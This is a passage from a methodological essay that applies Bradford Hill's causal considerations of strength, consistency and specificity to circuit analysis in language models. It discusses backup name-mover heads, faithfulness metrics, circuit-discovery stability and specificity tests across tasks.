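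The same thing happens inside a network. Suppose two heads can each supply the right answer. The first works on every prompt, and the second on only some of them:

| Second head works on | Answers changed by ablating the first | By ablating the second | By ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of prompts | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% of prompts | 70% | 0% | 100% |

The first head has the same function in both rows, but a researcher who ranks heads by ablation would call it minor in one case and dominant in the other. She would miss the second head altogether. Both rows could describe the same model, because the second head might work on 80% of one set of prompts and 30% of another. A test of sufficiency would do better, because copying the first head's activation into a run where neither head has the answer restores the answer every time in both cases.

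### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that this is a problem for the counterfactual account of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so neither passes the counterfactual test for a cause. This case is called overdetermination. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit a moment later, much as a backup head takes over when the main head is removed.

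Mueller says that ordinary ablation finds the preempting cause and misses only the backup. This holds only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the first cause, or if the researcher measures the first component's direct contribution. If the backup does fully compensate, removing the first cause leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who measures only the output will miss that cause too.

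Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do similar work usually add their contributions together, so removing any one of them has some visible effect, though it may be very small. If two neurons feed a third whose response has levelled off, removing either barely changes the third. Mueller rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case ablation would miss the same kinds every time.

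Testing every combination would solve the problem, but even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Mueller recommends searching through sets of components step by step, varying the prompts, and activating components where they are normally quiet as well as ablating them where they are active.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case is the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They replaced a head's activation with one from a sentence with three unrelated names, but let only chosen later components receive the replacement. Patching only the path to the output kept other heads from reacting, so they could measure each head's direct contribution. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the Name Mover Heads, contributed most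 to the correct name. In tests on other names, these heads copied whatever name they attended to more than 95% of the time. Two other heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lowered the score of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues then patched the paths into the Name Movers, which led them to the S-Inhibition Heads, and continued tracing back to the heads that detect the repeated name.

Ablating all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the ablated model and picked the eight heads with the largest direct influence as the Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like Name Movers, while others attended to both names equally or to the wrong one. The team guessed that training with dropout had made the model robust to losing components. They also had to allow for redundancy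 when they checked that each of the 26 heads belonged in the circuit. Removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, but for many heads this effect appeared only after the team had removed others.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same backups again. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the average logit difference on their prompts from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find backups, the method compares two ablations of each candidate head u:

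growth of u = effect of ablating u with the Name Movers removed − effect with them in place

Gong and colleagues ranked the model's other heads by this growth and scored the ranking on a scale where 1 puts every backup at the top and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranking scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ranking by ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. They also removed the Name Movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, and performance fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups keep the answer right.

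The method is less convincing elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged only 0.12. The method also needs a known set of heads to remove first, so if two unknown heads overdetermine an answer, it can't show where to start.

### Repair, or a standing counterweight?

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything is repairing itself. Suppose a Name Mover adds 3 to Mary's lead, and a later head always subtracts half of what the Name Mover adds. Together they contribute 1.5. If a researcher ablates the Name Mover, the later head subtracts nothing, so Mary's lead falls by 1.5 instead of 3. The later head seems to have made up half the loss, but it followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

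They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. When they varied the signal in these neurons, 68 of the 81 later directions they measured responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. These proportions may not hold more widely, because they chose the 81 directions for having weights that linked them to words such as "true" and "wrong". In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal.

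The distinction affects how to read a small effect. If the later head is a counterweight, ablation has correctly measured the Name Mover's net effect as 1.5. If the later head is a backup that switches on only when the Name Mover is ablated, ablation understates how much the Name Mover normally contributes.

Gong and colleagues' figures fit the counterweight account better than their word "dormant" suggests, because the backups were already contributing 0.57 before any ablation and contributed more as more Name Movers were removed. However, the appendix of *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes two processes in Pythia-410M, another small language model. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one by one, backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct path from the removed heads to the backups did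 not reproduce the backups' response, so they must have been reacting to some wider change in the model. A negative slope can describe both processes, but it doesn't show that they are the same mechanism.

### Faithfulness as a measure of strength

Because single ablations are so hard to interpret, researchers usually judge a whole circuit by its faithfulness, which as a formula is

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M) × 100%

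where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the average when only the circuit is intact. Wang and colleagues' 87% is 3.10 / 3.56.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better account. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It scored within 0.1 of the full model, or about 97% of the model's score, but they could much more easily show that it was incomplete. The score also isn't really a share of the model's performance, because a circuit can outperform the model if it leaves out components that lower the score. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 348% for one circuit and 7% for another on sentences with a temporarily ambiguous structure.

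Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then rescored the IOI circuit in several reasonable ways:

- Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores. When they did this only at the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe.
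- Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every word position lowered the score.
- Averaging over a larger set of sentences raised it, and sentences that began with the repeated name scored higher than the others.

Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands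 of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero.

Measurement error doesn't explain all of this variation. Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct algorithm was known. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods recovered the "true" circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the score. This seems right, and it is Rothman and Greenland's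 objection in another form, because the strength of a circuit also depends on what the experimenter leaves in place around it.

### What to report instead of one percentage

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, their model lost 13% of its logit difference. When Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Mover heads that do most of the copying, their model lost 11%. These figures don't show that the Name Movers matter about as much as everything outside the circuit.

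Reports should give the absolute effect and the baseline first, here a fall of 0.46 from 3.56 and a fall of 0.28 from 2.57. The baselines differ even though the model and the task are the same. Accuracy can differ more. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The most likely reason is that the first figure counts every sentence where the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", while the second counts only those where it ranks "Mary" above every other word. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues also found that the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%.

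Besides naming the method, such as "mean ablation", a report should state which inputs supplied the replacement values, which components and word positions the researcher changed, and how she averaged the results. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, a page from the same online guide as *The Neuroscience Lens*, also calls for the effect of ablating an equal number of randomly chosen components. Such details are easy to omit. The page's sample report on the IOI circuit gives a reduction of 0.73 in the logit difference and then an absolute effect of 2.1 logits, without stating a baseline. The two figures could both be true if 0.73 is a fraction of a baseline of about 2.9.

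Under the guide, researchers should also report a confidence interval, but an interval calculated from the prompts covers only the random error from sampling them. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* argues that in epidemiology an interval should allow for systematic error as well as random error before anyone decides whether an association is strong enough. For a circuit, this would mean reporting the range of results across several defensible ablations, and the spread across individual prompts beside the average.

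Where redundancy is likely, the researcher should also report the effect of removing suspected partners together. In the example of the two heads, the 20% figure is accurate but nearly useless on its own. If she reports 20% for the first head, none for the second and 100% for both, readers can see that the second head partly substitutes for the first.

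## Consistency: repeating a finding across prompts, methods, seeds and models

Two laboratories that ablate the same heads in GPT-2 small, on the same prompts and with the same replacement values, will get the same numbers. An exact repetition therefore checks little besides their code. Hill, whose second viewpoint was consistency, thought a repetition was worth more if it differed from the original study.

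### Why Hill wanted different studies

A study may need repeating because its result could be due to chance or to a fault in its design. With so many people looking for industrial hazards, some associations would pass a significance test by chance, and Hill thought that sometimes only further observations could expose them. To illustrate a design fault, he borrowed an example in which researchers ask patients admitted with a peptic ulcer about recent domestic crises, and use patients admitted for a hernia operation as controls. A man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia operation, but he must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study exactly will reproduce the error.

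Hill therefore gave more weight to similar results reached in quite different ways, such as looking back through patients' histories and following people forward in time. But he didn't insist on repetition. He knew of no other investigation like that of the South Wales nickel refiners, yet he had no difficulty drawing a conclusion from it.

A real cause can also act in one population and not in another. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* repeats an example from Rothman and Greenland, in which blood transfusions infect people with HIV only if the virus is present. A study in a place without the virus would find no effect, but it would not contradict a study in a place with it. Shimonovich and colleagues give a less extreme example with invented figures, in which overcrowding raises the risk of tuberculosis from 20% to 70% in one population and from 20% to 40% in another, perhaps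 because it interacts with some unknown factor. They use the term "transportability" for the question of whether an effect carries over to another population. An effect that doesn't carry over may still be real where researchers found it, but unexplained differences between studies may count against a causal claim.

GRADE, the system for rating medical evidence, reverses Hill's approach to consistency. Under *GRADE guidelines* (2011), reviewers may lower their rating when studies disagree, but they don't raise it when studies agree because, as Shimonovich and colleagues explain, those studies may share a bias. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025), part of a recent version of the system, defines inconsistency as unexplained variability in results. Reviewers should write down a few hypotheses beforehand, ideally three or fewer, about why results might differ and in which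 direction. One team predicted that starting HIV drugs early would be worse for tuberculosis patients with very few CD4 immune cells. The results leaned the other way, though not clearly (P = 0.12), so the hypothesis didn't explain the variability.

The reversal is partial, since Guyatt and colleagues also write that consistent results increase confidence in the pooled estimate. The rule is sensible for studies of the same design, but it gives no credit for agreement between studies with different faults, the kind Hill valued most.

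### Triangulation

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, describe triangulation, which means drawing a causal conclusion from several approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are probably unrelated. It works best if the biases point in opposite directions. Suppose researchers compare the past habits of bowel cancer patients with those of the general population. Patients tend to over-report habits they suspect of causing their illness, which exaggerates the effect. If the researchers instead use patients with other cancers as controls, this bias is less likely, but the habit may have contributed to those cancers too, which makes the effect look smaller. Neither bias easily explains an effect that appears in both comparisons.

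Two different study designs can still share a fault. Researchers can estimate how LDL cholesterol affects heart disease from a trial of statins, which lower it, or from a study of people with variants of the gene *HMGCR* that mimic statins. If statins also affect the heart by some other route, the variants probably do too, and both estimates will be wrong in the same way. Lawlor and colleagues also exclude several statistical analyses of one dataset, because these share measurement errors and unmeasured confounders.

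Even disagreement can be informative if researchers know which way each approach is likely to err. Lawlor and colleagues compare three estimates of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. The genetic estimate was the largest, followed by the estimate from long-term surveys and then the one from drug trials. Known biases should have exaggerated the survey and trial estimates, so they can't explain this order. Length of exposure can explain it, since exposure lasted about 55 years in the genetic study, 13 in the surveys and 5 in the trials.

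In *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century*, Fedak, Bernal and colleagues (2015) extend consistency to include agreement between different sciences. Laboratory work showed that a breakdown product of benzene causes cell changes that mark early leukaemia, and they argue that this reduced the need for more surveys of people exposed to benzene.

### What a failure to recur implies

A finding about a circuit can be repeated in at least seven ways, and a failure means something different in each:

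| What changes | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| Wording or type of prompt | The claim covers fewer inputs than it seemed to, or the model has several mechanisms for the task |
| Sample of similar prompts | The sample was too small, or some components are close to the cutoff for inclusion |
| Discovery method or its settings | A method is wrong, the methods measure different effects, or several circuits fit equally well |
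| Random seed used to train the model | Training can produce the behaviour in more than one way |
| Checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | The circuit had not yet formed, or the model later replaced it |
| Model size | Larger models use other means, or spread the work over more components |
| Model family | The circuit depends on a particular architecture or training data |

This table adapts a distinction that Shimonovich and colleagues drew for human populations. If a finding fails to repeat in the same network with different prompts, a different sample or a different method, that counts against the claim or narrows it. Changing the seed, checkpoint, size or family produces a different network, so a failure there may mean only that the finding isn't transportable. Researchers also have to match heads across networks by what they do, because head 9.9 in a retrained model needn't correspond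 to head 9.9 in the original.

### How stable are discovered circuits?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested the stability of EAP-IG, a popular automatic method for finding circuits. Patching every connection, or edge, between components takes too long in a large model. EAP (edge attribution patching) instead estimates each patch's effect by multiplying the difference in activation between two runs by a gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes with that activation. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two runs, which gives a better estimate when the score's response is curved. Researchers then combine each edge's scores across prompts and select a circuit from the edges that matter most.

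To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

One study searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, subject-verb agreement, and naming a year later than a given one. For each, it drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and reran the whole search on every dataset. The circuits were compared by their Jaccard index J, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct edges in the two. If two circuits are the same size and share a fraction s of their edges, J is s / (2 − s). The average J was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their edges. J was 0.790 with freshly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

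Oddly, reusing old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is more stable. However, the averages aren't fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, to separate real variation from EAP's errors. An edge's effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Under EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and one equal to the mean gives 10%. Edges with scores far above the cutoff should therefore be selected in almost every resample, and edges near it in only some.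 They acknowledge that their index weights all edges equally and might hide a stable core.

Some of their most striking figures come from very small circuits. In one Llama model on the Mary-and-John task, EAP-IG and a close variant produced circuits of six and nine edges. The circuits shared only one of their fourteen distinct edges, giving a Jaccard index (J) of 0.071. But each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. If neither circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, their disagreement is weak evidence about whether two good circuits would agree.

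Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity (J) is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score only 6/8, or 0.75.

Other searches have been more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three searches with different seeds and prompt subsets found equally faithful circuits, with a J of 0.8 to 1.0. Stability also depends on the size of the unit. In five searches of the protein model ESM-3, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

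### Different edges, same computation

Another method, ACDC, works backwards through the network and deletes each edge whose removal barely changes the output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer substantially changes the circuit it finds. Redundancy would explain this, because if either of two edges is enough to preserve the output, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

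Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined whether such differences matter. The model had to copy a sequence, producing D after A B C D … A B C. They used ACDC to find circuits for common tokens, rare tokens and two frequency bands in between, plus a mixed control. Three searches for each condition in each of five sizes of the Pythia language model produced 75 circuits. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger, but edges found for one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

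A null result like this could mean that the test was too weak. Makou and colleagues estimate that the smallest advantage they could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also trained small transformers to use two different rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their procedure detected this difference, so it can find separate mechanisms.

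Researchers have found that a common way of scoring circuits can create false agreement. The method keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits may therefore appear equally good because the scoring restored the same rejected connections to both.

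Circuits found on one variant of a task's prompts often failed on another in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which compared 136 pairs of variants using EAP-IG on 600 prompts for each variant. The median overlap (J) was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other's prompts and 0.54 when both did. This small difference makes overlap a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing, particularly since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks. Researchers should run each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that a mechanism has or hasn't recurred.

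### Features that reappear and features that don't

Consistency is a different problem for features, because researchers have to train a second network to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the SAE's random seed. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

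On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger. The unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for how rarely they are active.

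Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Different sets of features can describe the same region without any set being more real than the others. Ablating an unstable feature still has a real effect, but the claim that the feature is one of the model's own units depends on the seed.

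Dictionaries can also agree for uninteresting reasons. Archetypal SAEs, a variant designed to be more stable, produced more similar dictionaries, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes this to a shared starting point for training.

### Do two kinds of patching count as independent?

Agreement between two patching methods may be only replication. This is clearly the case for EAP and EAP-IG, which estimate the same effect with the same prompts and score, much like two statistical analyses of one dataset.

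Zero ablation and resample ablation have only partly different weaknesses. Zero ablation is more likely to produce off-distribution activations, while resample ablation can miss a component whose output is constant. If both methods find that a head matters, an off-distribution activation is a less likely explanation. But under either method, a backup head can compensate for the ablated one and hide the loss. Agreement that a head matters is therefore stronger evidence than agreement that it doesn't.

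Artificial states can distort the results of either kind of ablation, but not attention patterns recorded in undisturbed runs. Those patterns, however, may come from a head that doesn't affect the output. Wang and colleagues' case for the Name Mover Heads is stronger because it combines patching with attention patterns and a separate test of copying. This comes close to triangulation, though all three kinds of evidence rely on similar sentences.

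Lawlor and colleagues also require that the approaches address the same causal question. Causal tracing and model editing did not meet this condition. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should choose their approaches in advance. Otherwise, a researcher who tried five kinds of patching could report only the two that agree.

### A circuit that exists in only one model

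In most of these experiments the language model stayed the same, and "seed" meant the seed of a search or of an SAE. Makou and colleagues review some of the evidence that circuits recur in different models. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found consistent circuits for the Mary-and-John task across sizes of Pythia, and Gould and colleagues (2024) found successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", in several model families. The Pythia models share their training data and general design, which might explain their agreement, but agreement between families is harder to explain that way.

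Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in GPT-2 small and nobody can find it in any other model. She can reply that her claim was only about GPT-2 small. This is a good reply because a finding can hold in one setting and not in another, just as transfusions can be dangerous in one country and not in another. Hill accepted the nickel refiners as a unique case, and Guyatt and colleagues don't lower a rating for inconsistency when only one study exists.

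If she gives this reply, she can no longer say how language models in general perform the task. Joshi and colleagues treat the conditions under which a finding transfers as a separate question that needs its own assumptions. She also can't use the reply to excuse failures within GPT-2 small, such as a circuit that disappears when she draws new prompts of the same kind.

A researcher should also decide beforehand what would count as the same result, such as an effect of the same relative size or the same absolute size. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a treatment that always cuts risk by a third, which lowers it by 10 percentage points for high-risk patients and 1 point for low-risk patients. Similarly, a head responsible for a fifth of the logit difference accounts for 0.7 in a model where the total is 3.5, but only 0.2 where it is 1.

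A researcher's explanation for why a circuit is missing from some models is more convincing if she predicted where it would be missing. For example, if dropout explains GPT-2 small's backup heads, as Wang and colleagues guessed, such heads should be weaker or absent in models trained without dropout. A researcher could write down that prediction before looking at any of those models.

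## Specificity: does the circuit serve this behaviour or every behaviour?

Hill's third viewpoint, specificity, is about whether a suspected cause goes with one effect or with many. Some components recur across prompts, samples and methods because the model uses them for everything. *The Neuroscience Lens* gives the example of the residual stream at the first layer. Ablating it ruins the Mary-and-John task, but also every other task.

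### Nickel, milk and cigarettes

Among about a thousand workers and pensioners of the Welsh nickel refinery, Hill reported excess deaths from lung and nasal cancer but not from other causes. There were 11 deaths from other cancers, where national rates predicted 10 or 11, and 67 from all remaining causes, where they predicted 72. The excess occurred entirely among men who worked in the chemical processes. Hill considered this pattern a strong argument for causation. If the refiners had only been poorer or frailer than other men, they should have died more often of other things too.

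Hill also warned against making too much of specificity. Even the refinery caused two kinds of cancer. Milk had spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, and before the discovery of bacteria, anyone who insisted on specificity would have wrongly ruled out milk as a cause. Some critics of the smoking studies objected that smokers had higher death rates from many diseases. Hill replied that specificity can be a matter of degree. If smokers' death rates from other causes are up to 50% higher, but their rate from lung cancer is 900 to 1,000% higher, there is still "a specificity in the magnitude of the association".

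Rothman and Greenland's textbook, quoted in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, calls the demand for specificity "useless and misleading". In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), they reject it as a general rule because single events often have many effects, and they point out that people had used it to defend cigarettes. Blanchard (2022) replies in *Specificity of association in epidemiology* that this criticism misses Hill's position, which was that specificity is evidence for a cause but its absence is not evidence against one.

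### Effects that should be absent

Rothman and Greenland do accept one use of specificity, which the epidemiologist Noel Weiss proposed in 2002. Suppose cyclists who wear helmets have fewer head injuries. The helmets may protect them, or careful riders may be more likely to wear helmets and less likely to crash. Both explanations predict fewer head injuries, but only the second predicts fewer broken arms. If helmet wearers break their arms as often as other cyclists, carefulness is a poor explanation for the difference in head injuries.

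The test works because we already know that a helmet can't protect an arm. Nobody had a comparable reason to think that cigarette smoke would spare the heart or the bladder, so finding more disease in those organs among smokers didn't count against smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Specificity helps only where a theory predicts which effects should be absent.

Höfler concludes in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* that specificity is useful only when the causal system is simple and researchers already understand it well. Blanchard thinks this is too strict. Poverty, poor education and lack of social support cause many kinds of illness. If one of them produced a false association between an exposure and a disease, the exposure should also be associated with many other diseases. A specific association therefore makes this kind of confounding unlikely, even if nobody knows which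 social factor to suspect. The argument is weaker where social confounding isn't the main worry, as in studies of genes.

Epidemiologists now more often test specificity with a negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest that this may be more useful than Hill's original version because specific causes are so rare. Blanchard describes a 1986 case in which researchers were asking whether hormone replacement therapy prevented heart disease. Women who took the hormones also had a lower risk of violent death. Hormones could hardly have caused that, so the women must have differed in some other way, probably in their social circumstances. The same difference could explain why they had less heart disease.

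*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid control for detecting bias: the suspected cause must not affect it, and it must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Broken arms meet both conditions in the helmet example. Hay fever meets the first but not the second, because careless cycling doesn't cause it, so equal rates of hay fever wouldn't show whether the groups were equally careful. Even a good control can mislead. *Negative controls* (2023) warns that an unexpected association may come from measurement error instead of confounding, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and make a faulty study look sound.

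### A formal version of specificity

Miao (2025), in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies*, turns the idea into a statistical method. Suppose researchers record several exposures and several outcomes, and one hidden confounder is related to all of them. In the simplest version, the observed association between exposure k and outcome p is

association(k, p) = β(k, p) + δ(k) × α(p)

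where β(k, p) is the causal effect, δ(k) measures how closely exposure k is tied to the confounder, and α(p) is the confounder's effect on outcome p. The confounder therefore affects every cell, and its contributions form a regular pattern, like a multiplication table. If δ and α both take the values 1, 2 and 3, confounding alone produces the rows 1, 2, 3, then 2, 4, 6, then 3, 6, 9. If the middle cell contains 10 instead of 4, the other cells still show the pattern, and the extra 6 must be a causal effect.

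This works only if enough of the cells contain no causal effect, but researchers no longer have to know which ones. Miao's causal specificity assumption sets upper limits on how many exposures can affect an outcome and how many outcomes an exposure can affect. The limits can be loose. If three of ten exposures affect an outcome, assuming that no more than eight do is enough. Estimating the effects, rather than testing whether one exists, requires tighter limits, including that no exposure affects more than half of the outcomes.

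Miao also answers the problem of cigarettes by arguing that a cause can look unspecific because researchers have measured it too coarsely. Smoking as a single exposure is not specific at all, but smoke contains more than 7,000 chemicals. Certain nitrosamines are strongly implicated in lung cancer, while 4-aminobiphenyl may contribute to bladder cancer.

### A table of circuits and tasks

Ablation already removes confounding, but a circuit claim still needs specificity because an ablation can damage a network in many ways at once. This generic damage can occur because later components receive activations they can't handle or because every task depends on whatever the researcher removed. It could play the role that poverty plays in Blanchard's argument, though he does not discuss networks. If an ablation ruins one task and leaves comparable tasks intact, generic damage is a poor explanation.

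*The Neuroscience Lens* takes its version of the test from neuropsychology. If an injury to brain region A impairs speech, the region contributes to speech, but it may contribute to everything else as well. Suppose instead that injury to A impairs speech but not memory, and injury to B impairs memory but not speech. This pattern is called a double dissociation. It shows that neither region is just a general bottleneck, and it also rules out the possibility that one of the two abilities is simply more fragile. The guide recommends doing the same with several circuits, by ablating each one and measuring every task. Here is an illustration with three circuits, where each cell is the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

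| What the researcher ablates | Choosing a name | Addition | Comparing years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name circuit | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Addition circuit | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Year circuit | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Random components, same number | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A paper on a single circuit usually reports only one cell on the diagonal, here 50, 60 or 45, and by that measure all three circuits look important. The full table shows that the name and addition circuits are doubly dissociated, while the year circuit is closer to a general bottleneck.

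The random components show how much damage any ablation of that size does. Ablating them lowers the addition score by 10 points, the same as ablating the name circuit, so that drop is not evidence that the circuit contributes to addition. A fair control should also match the type of component, since an MLP block may matter much more than an attention head.

A researcher can summarise the table by comparing cells within a column. For task A, let Δ(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on A when she ablates the circuit for task B. Then

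specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks' circuits

The gap is 50 − (10 + 40)/2 = 25 for choosing a name and 45 − 10 = 35 for comparing years, even though the year circuit is the bottleneck. The gap shows whether ablating a task's own circuit harms that task more than ablating the others does, but not whether it also harms other tasks. Comparing cells within a row does show this, and the year circuit's advantage is then only 45 − 40 = 5. But row comparisons can also mislead, because any ablation will harm a fragile task. Averaged over all three circuits, both comparisons give 31.7 points, so an average gap can hide a bottleneck.

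The choice of control task matters as much as the arithmetic. Bots and colleagues' two conditions for epidemiology carry over fairly directly: the claimed circuit should have no part in the control task, and the control task should be about as vulnerable to generic damage as the original task. Any circuit would look specific if the model could do the control task almost regardless of damage, or if it was already guessing on that task and its accuracy could hardly get worse. Researchers should also use their theory of the circuit to predict in advance which tasks ablation will spare. The Name Mover Heads supposedly copy names, so ablating them should damage other tasks that end in copying a name, and that damage would support the claim.

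### Six tasks in five models

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani ran this test on a large scale in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard, from the ARC benchmark. They used two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and one of Qwen3 4B.

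For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's units by estimated importance and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The task's circuit S consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They estimated importance with EAP-IG and also with RelP (relevance patching), which multiplies the same difference in activation by a gradient calculated under modified rules.

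They measured how consistently the units recurred by

reuse = average over prompts i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, so reuse is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To find out whether the task's circuit mattered, they set its activations to zero on 200 new prompts and compared the result with a random control of the same size and mix of types:

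necessity = (accuracy with random units ablated − accuracy with S ablated) / accuracy with nothing ablated

Finally, they calculated the specificity gap for every task.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

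The circuits made of whole components were consistent but hardly specific. On average, ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific but less consistent, and they covered only a small part of what each prompt used.

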